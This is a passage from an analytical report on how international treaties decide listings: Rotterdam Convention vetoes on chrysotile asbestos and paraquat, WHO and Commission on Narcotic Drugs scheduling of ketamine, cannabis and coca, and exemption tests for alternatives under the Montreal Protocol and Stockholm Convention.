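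India's change of position did not last. Accounts of every meeting from 2013 to 2019 list Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe and India as objectors, while the other objectors varied. The Rotterdam Convention Alliance (2013), a campaign coalition, adds Ukraine and Vietnam for 2013. Hindry, in *A Pyrrhic victory for the Russian asbestos industry*, adds Pakistan and Cuba for 2015, and Chemistry World adds Syria for 2017.

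By 2019 Canada was speaking in favour of listing. Seven parties opposed it that year, the usual five plus Pakistan and Syria, citing a lack of new evidence of harm, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 May 2019* (2019). This is a weak reason, because the COP had accepted in 2006 that the existing evidence met the criteria. Six parties opposed listing in 2025, and the COP moved chrysotile to the agenda of its next meeting.

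### Paraquat and the other blocked chemicals

The weedkiller paraquat has a similar history. The COP has agreed that certain paraquat dichloride formulations meet all the criteria, but it has never listed them. At the 2025 meeting, Guatemala, Argentina, Paraguay, Ecuador, Guyana and Venezuela opposed listing the formulations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). All but Guyana also opposed a separate proposal to list paraquat itself, disputing that it met the criteria. None of these countries is among the five persistent objectors to chrysotile.

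Pesticides make up about two thirds of the chemicals listed but almost all of those the COP cannot agree to list, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026). Part of the difficulty is scientific, because some countries that ban a pesticide lack the capacity to run their own tests, and the committee has often struggled to assess their notifications.

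The COP sometimes lists chemicals that parties had earlier blocked. It failed to list endosulfan in 2008 but listed it in 2011. In 2025, with every party's support, it listed carbosulfan and concentrated formulations of fenthion, two pesticides it had failed to list in 2022.

### The objectors' case

Canada and Kyrgyzstan had a good legal point in 2006 that meeting the criteria does not automatically lead to a listing. If it did, the COP's decision under Article 7 would be a formality, and the drafters could have written an automatic rule, as they nearly did in Article 8 for the older chemicals. Some of the requests for more evidence were also reasonable at the time, because governments had only a summary of a WHO report and were waiting for the full text. The WHO told the 2006 meeting that safer substitutes existed.

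In *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile" defends the product itself as the safest commercial fibre and a fire-resistant material for roofing, facade boards and pipes. The alliance has an obvious interest and somewhat overstates its support, crediting ten countries with a "consolidated position" although Venezuela, Cuba and Iran had asked for further discussion.

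Supporters usually answer that a listing only shares information. Objectors think it also discourages people from buying the product, and for pesticides they can point to certification rules. FAO and WHO guidelines use listing in Annex III as one criterion for classifying a pesticide as "highly hazardous", and private bodies that certify farm produce use that classification to ban pesticides. A farmer who uses a listed weedkiller could therefore lose access to certified markets, even though the listing leaves every government free to import it. Brazil asked the 2025 COP to have the FAO and the WHO stop using Annex III as a criterion. The European Union replied that the COP cannot dictate to other organisations.

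Observers at the meeting rejected the claim about certification, reporting that the major certifiers had already designated the proposed chemicals as hazardous, in which case a listing would change little. Parties asked for FAO and WHO experts to answer questions, but none were available, and the COP invited a joint FAO and WHO panel to discuss the criterion. The mechanism is real, but nobody at the meeting established how much trade it affects.

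The pesticide guidelines do not apply to asbestos, so the argument that listing would reduce demand has to rest on how buyers react. Liberia and Norway, which supported listing chrysotile, helped the objectors in 2006 by arguing that it could encourage the search for alternatives, which amounts to saying that it would reduce demand. The Secretariat already circulates information about chrysotile and other chemicals whose listing has been blocked, so exporters who keep fighting the listing presumably fear more than the release of that information.

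### The 2023 vote and the agenda for COP-13

Governments have looked for ways around the veto since at least 2008. Switzerland proposed six that year, including voting on listings and creating a separate annex for blocked chemicals. Most participants preferred to leave the treaty alone, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2008* (2008). Argentina and Canada feared that voting would create a dual system and weaken the convention. The United States and Russia, which were not yet parties, indicated that abandoning consensus might jeopardise their ratification. Norway wanted chrysotile listed but also wanted to keep the consensus rule.

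The COP voted on the separate annex in 2023, after listing only one of seven candidates. The annex would have contained the chemicals that the COP could not list, and the consent procedure would have applied to them among the countries that ratified the change. Because it was a new annex rather than an addition to Annex III, a three-quarters majority could have adopted it despite objections. The proposal failed by what Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls a slim margin.

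The proposal failed narrowly, so slightly more than a quarter of the voting parties opposed it. Unless few parties voted, that is many more governments than have ever spoken against listing chrysotile. Some of them were probably defending the consensus rule rather than chrysotile.

The next COP, the thirteenth, is due to meet in Panama City from 19 to 30 April 2027, according to Down To Earth (2026). Eight proposals carry over from 2025: chrysotile, paraquat, the paraquat dichloride formulations, acetochlor, chlorpyrifos, iprodione, mercury and methyl bromide. The committee has since sent the COP a guidance document on the insecticide methyl parathion. In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed removing any item from the agenda after three unsuccessful meetings, which would have helped opponents of listing chrysotile, but it withdrew the proposal.

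### Whether the veto carries the economics

Economic considerations, which the drafters kept out of Annex II, appear to have returned as grounds for a veto. The 2006 decision supports this reading, because a government that accepts that the criteria are met but still refuses to list must be relying on something outside them. Ukraine and Iran raised doubts about substitutes, which the Stockholm committee examines in its second stage, but Rotterdam has no second stage. IndustriALL's *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed* attributes the 2017 block to countries with commercial interests in asbestos. Canada had already accepted in 2006 that the criteria were met, so its later change of sides also looks like a change of policy.

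Parties that object to listing chrysotile rarely cite economic reasons. Under the consensus rule, a party can block a listing without giving a reason, so it does not have to defend the product openly even after a public finding that it is dangerous. Parties that do give a reason often return to the science. If their real concern is economic, the procedure has let them hide it instead of raising it at a later stage.

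The veto comes from Article 22, not from the criteria. If Annex II had included an economic test and chrysotile had passed it, Russia could still have blocked the listing. Under the present criteria but with a three-quarters vote, the COP would probably have listed chrysotile long ago, since even the asbestos unions claimed only ten opponents of listing in 2019.

Chlorpyrifos allows a comparison because the parties to both treaties considered it at the same joint meeting in 2025. Russia sought a Stockholm exemption for rapeseed, then within days opposed the much milder Rotterdam listing, saying that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria. Unlike Stockholm, Rotterdam gave Russia no exemption to bargain for, so it could only agree to the listing or refuse. The comparison is rough because the Stockholm COP can also fall back on a three-quarters vote, which makes holding out less useful.

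In 2025, some parties called for attention to the socioeconomic implications of listing, and for financial and technical assistance that could enable more countries to agree to it. Others replied that the committee was doing its job and that the problem was the parties blocking its recommendations. A socioeconomic evaluation in 2006 might have established which substitutes Ukraine and Iran distrusted and what switching would cost them, but either country could still have refused to agree to the listing.

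## WHO recommendation and Commission decision under the drug conventions

One government can block a Rotterdam listing, but under the UN drug conventions governments list substances by majority vote. Only 53 governments vote at any one time, as members of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body under the UN's Economic and Social Council. Their decisions also bind parties without a seat. The World Health Organization (WHO) usually supplies the science, and each of the three treaties has a different rule for how far an expert finding binds the Commission.

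### The three treaty texts

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. Under Article 3, WHO must find that a substance is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already in Schedule I or II, or that it can be converted into such a drug. The Commission "may, in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO, then add the substance to a schedule. The Commission can therefore refuse, but it cannot substitute a listing of its own. Under WHO's review guidance (2009), the Commission must accept or refuse a recommendation whole, except that it can place a drug in Schedule I alone when WHO has proposed both Schedule I and the stricter Schedule IV. According to the UN's official commentary on the treaty, the Commission should in principle accept WHO's medical findings and base any refusal on other grounds, such as administrative or social ones.

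Under the 1961 Single Convention, the Commission decides by a simple majority of the members present and voting. The decision takes effect for each party when that party receives notice of it, though any party can ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision within ninety days of receiving the notice. The Commission can also place a substance under Schedule I controls provisionally while WHO is still assessing it.

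The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as amphetamines, barbiturates and tranquillisers. Article 2 calls for two findings from WHO. The first is that the substance can cause dependence and act on the central nervous system in specified ways, or that its abuse and ill-effects resemble those of a listed substance. The second is that there is enough evidence that people abuse it, or are likely to, on a scale that warrants international control. Because of the second finding, WHO assesses risk and not only hazard.

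WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission also bears in mind "economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors". It can choose a different schedule from the one WHO proposed. A listing needs votes from two thirds of the Commission's whole membership, so an abstention or an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. The chair put the threshold at 36 votes during the March 2026 session, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026).

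The 1988 convention against illicit traffic covers precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make drugs. The International Narcotics Control Board, an expert body that monitors the drug treaties, assesses these chemicals, and WHO has no formal role. Article 12 requires the Board to consider the "extent, importance and diversity" of a chemical's legal uses, and how easily both legal users and traffickers could switch to other substances. The Board's assessment binds the Commission on scientific matters, and a listing again requires a two-thirds majority.

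Substitutes therefore count both for and against control. Controlling a chemical costs little if factories can easily switch to a substitute, but it also achieves little if traffickers can do the same. The report of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2015) notes that traffickers keep replacing controlled chemicals with unlisted ones. Of the three treaties, the 1988 convention brings in economic facts at the earliest stage, probably because many precursors are ordinary industrial chemicals.

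### The Expert Committee on Drug Dependence

WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence carries out its assessments. The Director-General chooses the members from WHO's panels of specialists, whereas governments nominate the experts who review chemicals under the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions. Industry scientists can advise WHO's working groups but cannot join the committee's meeting. Companies and other interested parties can present data at a separate session beforehand.

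A review normally has two steps. In a pre-review, the committee decides whether there is enough information to justify a critical review. In the critical review, it decides whether to recommend control. The committee goes straight to a critical review if a government has formally proposed a listing, if the Commission has asked for one, or if a clandestinely made substance is especially dangerous and has no recognised medical use. WHO staff draft a report under eighteen headings, from chemistry and toxicology to industrial use and legal trade, and send health ministries a questionnaire. Two experts review the drafts, and WHO publishes them at least thirty days before the meeting. The committee tests the substance against the 1961 convention first and turns to the 1971 convention only if the substance does not fit the first. Its discussions are confidential.

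The committee does not confine itself to danger. The 1971 convention requires WHO to assess how useful a substance is in medicine, and the committee uses that judgement to choose a schedule:

- Schedule I: an especially serious risk to public health, and very limited usefulness in treatment, if any
- Schedule II: a substantial risk, and little to moderate usefulness
- Schedule III: a substantial risk, and moderate to great usefulness
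- Schedule IV: a smaller but still significant risk, and anything from little to great usefulness

The risk is the same for Schedules II and III, so only usefulness separates them. The 1961 convention also includes a test of alternatives, as some environmental treaties do. A drug belongs in its Schedule IV only if it is particularly dangerous and has no substantial therapeutic advantage over drugs outside that schedule. The Council of the European Union (2026) accordingly describes the schedules as a classification by therapeutic value, risk of abuse and danger to health.

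Risk still counts for more than therapeutic usefulness. In 2014 the committee found no therapeutic use for the stimulant mephedrone, but recommended Schedule II instead of Schedule I because it rated the risk as substantial rather than especially serious. None of the scheduling criteria covers uses outside medicine, although the staff report has a heading for industrial use.

### Two industrial chemicals in 2015

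That omission mattered for gamma-butyrolactone (GBL) and 1,4-butanediol. The body converts both into GHB, which the 1971 convention already controls. The Expert Committee rated the risk from their abuse as especially serious and found no defined therapeutic use. It acknowledged their important industrial uses but, following its criteria, recommended placing them in Schedule I, the strictest schedule.

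At the Commission's session in March 2015, several speakers said that the car, electronics, aerospace and plastics industries needed the two chemicals, that the chemicals had no equivalent substitute, and that listing them would have an unacceptable effect on trade. The Commission decided by consensus not to list either in Schedule I. Its report records no challenge to the committee's findings on abuse, so this is a fairly clear example of governments accepting a scientific finding but refusing a listing on economic grounds. If the Narcotics Control Board had assessed the chemicals as precursors under the 1988 convention, it would have had to consider their industrial uses before making any recommendation.

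WHO recommended listing ten other substances at the same session, none of which had a licensed medical use. The Commission listed all ten.

### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people also take recreationally. Health workers can inject it where they have neither the equipment nor the specialists for anaesthetic gases, and WHO lists it as an essential medicine. In March 2014 China asked the UN to place it in Schedule I of the 1971 convention. According to IDPC's *Against WHO advice, China pushing for ketamine scheduling* (2015), China cited a report in which the Narcotics Control Board called ketamine the most widely abused uncontrolled substance in Asia.

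That June, the Expert Committee examined China's evidence and again advised against international control. It accepted that some countries had a serious problem but did not think the worldwide risk to public health was large enough to justify it. It said those countries could impose their own controls, as long as surgeons and vets could still get the drug.

In *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate* (UNGASS on Drugs, 2015), the drug-policy researcher Martin Jelsma argued that ketamine was the only anaesthetic available for essential surgery in most rural areas of developing countries, where more than two billion people live. He expected a listing in any schedule to reduce supplies, but did not estimate by how much. His fear was reasonable, since some speakers at the March 2015 session complained that medicines already controlled under the 1971 convention were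 hard to obtain for serious diseases.

Governments disagreed over whether the Commission could list a substance against WHO's advice. The O'Neill Institute's *Scheduling Ketamine under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971* framed the question as whether WHO has a veto. According to the UN's 1976 commentary, the Commission may not control a substance if WHO finds that it lacks the dangerous properties described in Article 2, because WHO's assessment is determinative. Jelsma relied on this passage to conclude that the Commission could not even vote on China's proposal.

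In the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015), the UN's lawyers reasoned that WHO's medical findings alone cannot settle the Commission's decision, because Article 2 requires the Commission to weigh every relevant factor. They added that their view was not definitive.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The lawyers pointed out that the Commission had rejected WHO recommendations before, but those were recommendations to list, and refusing to list a substance that WHO considers dangerous is different from listing one against WHO's advice. In the two cases they found where WHO had advised against control, the Commission did not impose or keep it. The weakness in Jelsma's argument is that the passage, as the lawyers quote it, covers substances without dangerous properties, whereas the committee based its advice on ketamine on the scale of the abuse.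 Whether a problem is large enough to "warrant" international control is not a purely scientific question, as the Stockholm dispute over brominated dioxins showed.

The committee's criteria also make it hard to justify leaving ketamine off the list because of its medical value. For a dangerous drug that is also very useful, they point to Schedule III or IV. On 4 March 2015 China changed its request to Schedule IV, saying it wanted to protect medical supplies. It then proposed postponing the decision because several states had reservations. The Commission agreed by consensus and asked WHO for more information. AVMA's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine* reports that the committee later repeated its advice. Ketamine is still not under international control, although Kenya raised its growing misuse again at the March 2026 session.

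### The cannabis votes of December 2020

Cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, although Canada told the Commission that the Expert Committee had never assessed it scientifically until the review that led to these votes. In January 2019 WHO forwarded six recommendations. The Commission discussed them for almost two years and voted on 2 December 2020. The CND Blog's *CND 63rd Session Reconvened* (2020), a set of unofficial notes, gives the results:

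| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV, keeping them in Schedule I | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Add dronabinol (delta-9-THC) to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Do the same for other forms of THC | – | – | – | No vote |
| Delete the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
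| Add a footnote freeing cannabidiol preparations with up to 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Add certain medicines containing THC to Schedule III | – | – | – | Rejected without a vote |

The committee made the first recommendation because cannabis was less harmful than heroin, the fentanyl analogues and the other drugs in Schedule IV, and because cannabis preparations had shown medical promise for pain, epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. Medical benefit was therefore part of the expert finding. The United States voted in favour and called the change "consistent with the science" (Fletcher, 2020, *UN Commission On Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis*).

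The change did not require any government to relax its controls. Cannabis stayed under the full controls of Schedule I, and Article 39 lets any party keep stricter rules. Many opponents worried about how the public would interpret the decision. Turkey, Egypt and Iran feared that people would conclude that cannabis was harmless, a social consideration of the kind the commentary allows. But Singapore, and Russia on behalf of a group of 29 states, also said that the evidence did not justify the change, which is a question WHO is supposed to settle.

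The result depended on the voting rule. Kenya argued that the change should have required a two-thirds majority. Under the 1971 convention's rule, it would have needed 36 votes and fallen nine short.

The dronabinol proposal failed for more technical reasons. Dronabinol was in the 1971 convention, and WHO wanted to move it into the 1961 convention beside cannabis because the two have almost identical effects. Adding it to the 1961 convention took a simple majority, but deleting it from the 1971 convention took two thirds, so the Commission could have ended up controlling it under both. Members agreed beforehand to treat the addition as rejected if the deletion failed, but the addition was itself voted down. Canada, El Salvador, Mexico, the United States and Uruguay voted against it after supporting the first change. El Salvador found the proposal too complex and insufficiently supported by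 evidence. The proposals on other forms of THC and on THC medicines depended on this one, so they failed too.

WHO considered the entry for extracts and tinctures redundant because the treaty already controls them as "preparations" of cannabis. EU states agreed that deleting the entry would not change the level of control, but Peru feared that traffickers could escape prosecution.

The footnote received the fewest votes, although it had the strongest scientific case. Cannabidiol is not intoxicating, and WHO found that it had no potential for abuse or dependence. The United Kingdom objected that the footnote conflicted with its own law and that 0.2 per cent was the wrong limit for THC. Canada voted for the footnote but said that other governments disliked using a footnote to declare that something was not controlled, and suggested that WHO redraft it. WHO conceded that some countries might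 struggle to measure such small amounts of THC. Most of these objections concerned the drafting, and WHO could have discovered them earlier. Kenya objected to the substance, saying that the proposal would permit recreational use.

### Coca leaf and the 2026 session

In October 2025 the Expert Committee completed its first critical review of coca leaf in more than thirty years. WHO (2026) reports that the committee found no significant public health risk in traditional coca chewing or coca tea. The committee still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, because coca is easy and profitable to turn into cocaine and the cocaine market is growing fast.

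The Commission did not vote on the committee's conclusion about coca in March 2026. WOLA's *Coca Chronicles 5* explains that only proposals to add or move a substance go to a vote under the 1961 convention. WHO's statement that the Commission "confirmed" the conclusion therefore overstates what happened, since the Commission took no decision on coca. It did list three synthetic drugs (two opioids and a cannabinoid), and no member voted against any of them.

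The recommendation depended on the term "convertible", which WHO's guidance applies to a substance that a clandestine manufacturer could easily and profitably transform into a controlled drug. TNI's *Coca review denouement* argues that this rule is meant for precursors that undergo a chemical change, whereas solvents only extract the cocaine already in coca leaf. It also points out that the committee never applied the rule to other plants it reviewed, such as khat and kratom. The objection has some merit, although the guidance's definition can be read to cover coca.

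TNI's second and more damaging argument is that the committee did not show how removing the leaf from the schedules would weaken the remaining controls. Other articles of the 1961 convention control coca growing and cocaine production, and they would still apply if the leaf were removed. TNI estimates that extracting a kilogram of cocaine from legal tea would take about 700,000 tea bags and cost far more than the drug sells for. It suspects that political warnings from France, Peru and the United States influenced the committee, but offers no direct evidence. Even so, a committee of medical experts has no special authority on how a change in the schedules would affect the cocaine trade, which is a question about policy and policing.

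### How far the split protects the science

States cannot formally rewrite WHO's findings, which has some value. When the Commission refused to list GBL, for example, WHO's finding that GBL abuse was especially serious remained on record. The 1961 convention gives WHO more power, because the Commission cannot list or remove a drug without its recommendation. This protects people from listings with no scientific support, but governments have nothing to vote on if they think WHO has made a mistake, as critics believe it did over coca.

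The system does not oblige states to act on a finding. In 2015 and 2026 the Commission followed nearly every recommendation to list, but most of those substances had no legal users to object. Disagreement came over industrial chemicals and cannabis, where governments had more at stake. Members do not have to explain their votes, so it is often impossible to tell whether a state rejected WHO's science or accepted it and gave priority to something else.

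A benefit's legal weight also depends on where it enters the procedure. Medical usefulness is part of WHO's assessment, so the 1971 convention protects it as it does other medical findings. Industrial usefulness is only one of the factors the Commission may weigh. But the industrial users of GBL won easily, while the medical case for cannabis prevailed by two votes, so legal status seems to matter less than how many governments care about the use.

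WHO says that the 2026 decisions reflect a shared commitment to policies "firmly rooted in scientific assessment". Russia's group and Algeria drew a different lesson from the cannabis votes. Both asked WHO to coordinate more closely with the drug control bodies in Vienna, and Russia's group wanted this to happen before WHO issues recommendations. Closer coordination might have caught the drafting problems with the cannabidiol footnote, but it would also give enforcement concerns more influence over the science. WOLA thinks these concerns already have too much influence. It complains that observers from the Narcotics Control Board and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime attended the coca meeting, while WHO refused to admit an observer with Indigenous expertise.

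The critics want WHO's advice on ketamine to be final but dispute its advice on coca. These positions are compatible if WHO followed its criteria on ketamine and not on coca, but in both cases the critics favour less control.

The Commission has set up a panel of nineteen independent experts to recommend improvements to the drug control system before a review in 2029. TNI wants the panel to examine the scheduling problems that the coca case exposed. The Commission selects ten members, the UN Secretary-General five, the Narcotics Control Board three and WHO one.

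## Availability of alternatives as a test in ozone and chemical controls

Under the 1988 drug convention, experts consider substitutes before they recommend controlling a precursor. Under the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987), much of this assessment happens after the parties set a date for ending production of a substance. A government whose industries still lack a substitute by that date can ask for an exemption. The Stockholm Convention's committee studies alternatives before a chemical is listed and reviews certain remaining uses afterwards.

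### Three panels and a phase-out date

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how ozone loss affects health, crops and wildlife. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) looks at which industries still use the controlled substances, what could replace them and at what cost. It also has committees for particular uses, including one for the fumigant methyl bromide.

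The three panels are separate bodies, but they work in parallel, and no rule requires TEAP to wait until the scientists have reached a conclusion.

Parties add a new substance by amending the Montreal Protocol, and each country then has to ratify the amendment. Once a substance is covered, they can tighten its phase-out schedule through a quicker procedure called an adjustment. *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997), which set the schedule for methyl bromide, cites the Article 6 assessments as its basis. Those assessments include technical and economic information, so a phase-out date already reflects a rough estimate of when most users will be able to switch. Exemptions are for users who turn out to be unable to switch by then.

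### Essential uses

In 1992, the parties agreed on a general test for exemptions. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

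If the protocol covered velorine, a workshop that used it to clean valves for aircraft oxygen masks might pass the first condition, but one that used it to clean costume jewellery would probably fail, even if losing velorine put it out of business. The first condition depends on what the product is for, not on how much money its makers would lose. Cost matters only under the second condition, where an alternative must be economically feasible to count.

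Even when a use meets both conditions, new production is allowed only if the user has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and existing stocks are too small or too impure to meet the need.

A government nominates a use as essential at least nine months before the meeting that decides on it, or six months for halons (gases used to put out fires). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) then recommends the quantity and duration needed, affordable emission controls, and ways to bring a substitute to market sooner. Its later reports also consider which uses should no longer count as essential.

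In Decision IV/25, the parties asked TEAP to apply the whole test, which includes judging whether society needs the use. Chemists and engineers therefore advise on a question that is largely about values, although the parties make the final decision.

### Methyl bromide and market disruption

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests, weeds and fungi before planting, and warehouses use it to fumigate stored food. The 1997 schedule required industrialised countries to cut production and imports to 75 per cent of the 1991 level in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001, 30 per cent in 2003 and zero in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015 to reach zero.

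Few fumigated crops are necessary for society to function, so the parties wrote an easier test for methyl bromide at the same meeting. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" only if the nominating government determines that going without methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption" and that the user has no feasible and acceptable alternative suited to the crop and the circumstances.

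Economic loss is therefore a ground for exemption in its own right. Decision IX/6 does not define a significant disruption or specify which market to look at, so a government could count the collapse of tomato growing in one region as a significant disruption, even if shoppers could buy tomatoes from somewhere else.

The decision asks TEAP to review whether alternatives exist and whether the user has met the further conditions, but not whether the market would be disrupted. The only judge it names for disruption is the government that wants the exemption. One argument for this is that a national agriculture ministry knows its own growers better than an international panel does. An exaggerated claim of disruption is also not enough by itself to justify an exemption, because TEAP can still report that a substitute would work.

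The further conditions resemble those for essential uses but add a duty to look for substitutes. Industrialised countries must show that they have research programmes to develop and deploy alternatives. Developing countries must show that they will adopt feasible alternatives once these are confirmed as suitable, that they have applied for help in finding them, or both.

Some invented figures show how the test works. In 2005 the country in the example above asks for 200 tonnes. TEAP finds that growers who account for 50 of those tonnes could use another fumigant. The other growers account for the remaining 150 tonnes but would need only 120 if they covered their fields with gas-tight film, so TEAP recommends 120. The government replies that the film tears on stony ground, and the parties grant 130. If the country already has 30 tonnes in store, it may produce or import only 100.

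The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, for 2006 and 2007, has one table for critical-use exemptions and another for permitted production and consumption. A country whose exemption exceeds its permitted production has to make up the difference from stocks. Its *Decision XIX/9*, for 2008 and 2009, tells governments to request the use of film, deep injection or other means of reducing emissions wherever feasible. National regulators then turn the exemption into law. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) authorised American critical uses for that year and set the amount that firms could produce, import or take from pre-phase-out inventories.

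The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a party use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency after notifying the Secretariat, before anyone has checked its case. TEAP and the Secretariat then evaluate the use against the critical-use criteria and report to the next meeting.

Requests for exemptions fell over time. When the parties granted exemptions for 2015 and 2016, they recognised "significant reductions" in many countries' nominations, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/6*. But some critical uses lasted much longer than negotiators had planned in 1997. The parties were still agreeing critical-use categories at their thirtieth meeting in 2018, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9* reminded industrialised countries that future requests must show research into alternatives.

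This record suggests that users can find substitutes after control begins, but it is hard to say how much the research duty contributed. Growers also faced a shrinking supply and repeatedly had to justify their needs, while makers of rival products had a growing market to compete for.

### What makes an alternative feasible

Neither Montreal decision sets the cost at which an alternative stops being economically feasible. That cost can depend on whether one firm switches or all of them do.

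A hypothetical workshop has annual sales of €200,000 and a profit of €6,000. Washing parts in detergent instead of velorine would add €9,000 a year to its costs. If it switched alone, it would lose €3,000 a year, and its owner could truthfully say that detergent was not feasible. If every workshop had to switch, they could recover the cost by raising their prices by 4.5 per cent, as long as their customers kept buying. An assessor who asks about feasibility while velorine is on sale may therefore get a different answer from one who asks after a ban, even though detergent costs the same.

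This effect is a reason to be wary of evidence about alternatives that firms supply before a listing. It does not help all users equally. Growers who compete with farms in a country that still allows the chemical cannot raise prices as easily, and neither can subsistence farmers who sell very little. When the observer from China objected that substitutes for chlorpyrifos cost three to four times as much, part of the question was who would pay the extra cost.

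A test of alternatives also has to define the purpose they must serve. Crop rotation is an alternative to methyl bromide if the purpose is to grow food, but not if it is to grow strawberries in the same field every year. Decision IX/6 leans towards the narrower reading because it refers to the particular crop and circumstances.

Feasibility can even affect how a treaty defines a listed item. The Stockholm entry for MCCPs, the plastics additives listed in 2025, applies to mixtures that contain more than 3 per cent of them by weight. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Kazuhide Kimbara, the review committee's Japanese member, said the negotiators had based this threshold on what production processes could achieve. Other members recalled that it was meant to make ratification easier. The campaign group Alaska Community Action on Toxics wants to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

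The threshold is due for review, and several participants argued that there was no point in collecting more hazard data on MCCPs below 3 per cent, because the committee and the COP had already agreed that these chemicals meet the criteria. They were right that toxicology cannot justify the figure. But a reader who saw only the annex might assume that mixtures containing 2 per cent MCCPs are safe.

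### DDT for malaria and PFOS for ants

The insecticide DDT was one of the original entries in Annex B of the Stockholm Convention. A party may use it only against insects that spread disease, in line with WHO guidance, and only when the party has no alternative that is locally safe, effective and affordable. At least every three years, the COP and WHO must evaluate whether countries still need DDT.

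The word "locally" makes this a national test, much like the one for methyl bromide. An insecticide that works in one country may fail in another where mosquitoes are resistant to it, and a health ministry may be unable to afford a product that richer countries consider cheap. A mistake also has different consequences than it does in the strawberry fields, because people die of malaria if a ministry gives up DDT and its replacement fails.

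DDT shows that a treaty can list a dangerous substance and still allow a use that nobody can yet replace. But the permission has no fixed end date, so there is less pressure to develop a substitute. More pressure might not achieve much anyway, since the customers would mostly be health services in poor countries, which are not a very attractive market.

The committee first assessed alternatives for chemicals already on the list at its seventh meeting, when it looked at DDT, endosulfan and some uses of PFOS. It is now reviewing PFOS again. Most countries' exemption for PFOS in fire-fighting foam was set to expire at the end of 2025, although the COP gave South Korea until June 2030. Killing leaf-cutting ants is one of the few uses still permitted after 2025, and it has no automatic end date because it is an "acceptable purpose".

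Supplies of PFOS may run out while its use is still permitted. An observer from China told the committee in 2025 that the country had stopped producing PFOS and the related compound PFOSF by December 2023. The International Panel on Chemical Pollution, a network of scientists, reported that Brazil had imported none from China in 2023 or 2024. Valentina Bertato of Belgium wanted updated production figures to help decide whether the remaining production should move to a time-limited exemption. Falling imports would support such a change, but Timo Seppälä of Finland warned that some uses need so little PFOS that stocks could last for years.

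### PFOB in inhalers

Some inhalers deliver a drug on tiny porous particles. Manufacturers use perfluorooctyl bromide (PFOB), which is not listed, to make the particles. They make PFOB from perfluorooctyl iodide (PFOI), which falls under the Stockholm entry for the industrial chemical PFOA. A specific exemption allows this use of PFOI until 2036 at the latest, and the committee began its first review of the exemption in 2025.

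The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told the committee that inhaler production uses about 15 tons of PFOB a year. It estimated that gas-capture equipment keeps the release of PFOI into the environment below 6 grams, and that the finished inhaler contains less than 2 parts per billion of PFOI.

PFOI is as hazardous in an inhaler factory as anywhere else, but the risk looks low because the release is so small, and the product benefits patients with asthma and chronic lung disease. This is a reasonable basis for an exemption. Comparing 15 tons with 6 grams can still mislead, because the 15 tons measure how much PFOB the industry uses, not how many patients depend on it.

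The estimates also come from the industry that wants to keep the exemption, and their global coverage was unclear. Bertato asked whether the volumes included users outside the association. The federation knew of two companies that used PFOB, one of them in inhalers for cystic fibrosis, but could not say how many firms were involved with the inhalers. Xuezhi Xiao said that his enquiries had not suggested any production in China, although some information suggested otherwise. Martien Janssen of the Netherlands asked about workers' exposure, which a figure for environmental releases would not include.

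If only two companies use PFOB, most inhalers are presumably made without it. Whether an alternative exists then depends on how the purpose of using PFOB is defined. If the purpose is to treat asthma, other inhalers may already be alternatives, although a patient who does well on one product may not do as well on another. If the purpose is to make this kind of particle, the manufacturers have to replace PFOB or change the whole process, and the federation said that changing the process would require new clinical trials and approvals. The federation is testing replacements at scale and expects to know more by the next review.

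The 2036 limit gives the companies a reason to finish this work. An observer from South Africa thought the companies should be doing more, and added that inhalers were also causing concern under the Montreal Protocol. The committee asked for further information by December 2025 and put the exemption back on its agenda for September 2026.

### DBDPE and harmful substitution

A substitute that works well and costs little can still turn out to be harmful. When the COP listed the flame retardant decaBDE in 2017, many manufacturers needed something similar for electronics, vehicles, building materials and textiles. According to Norway's 2026 nomination, which the National Law Review summarises, production and use of decabromodiphenyl ethane (DBDPE) had grown over the past decade, largely as a replacement.

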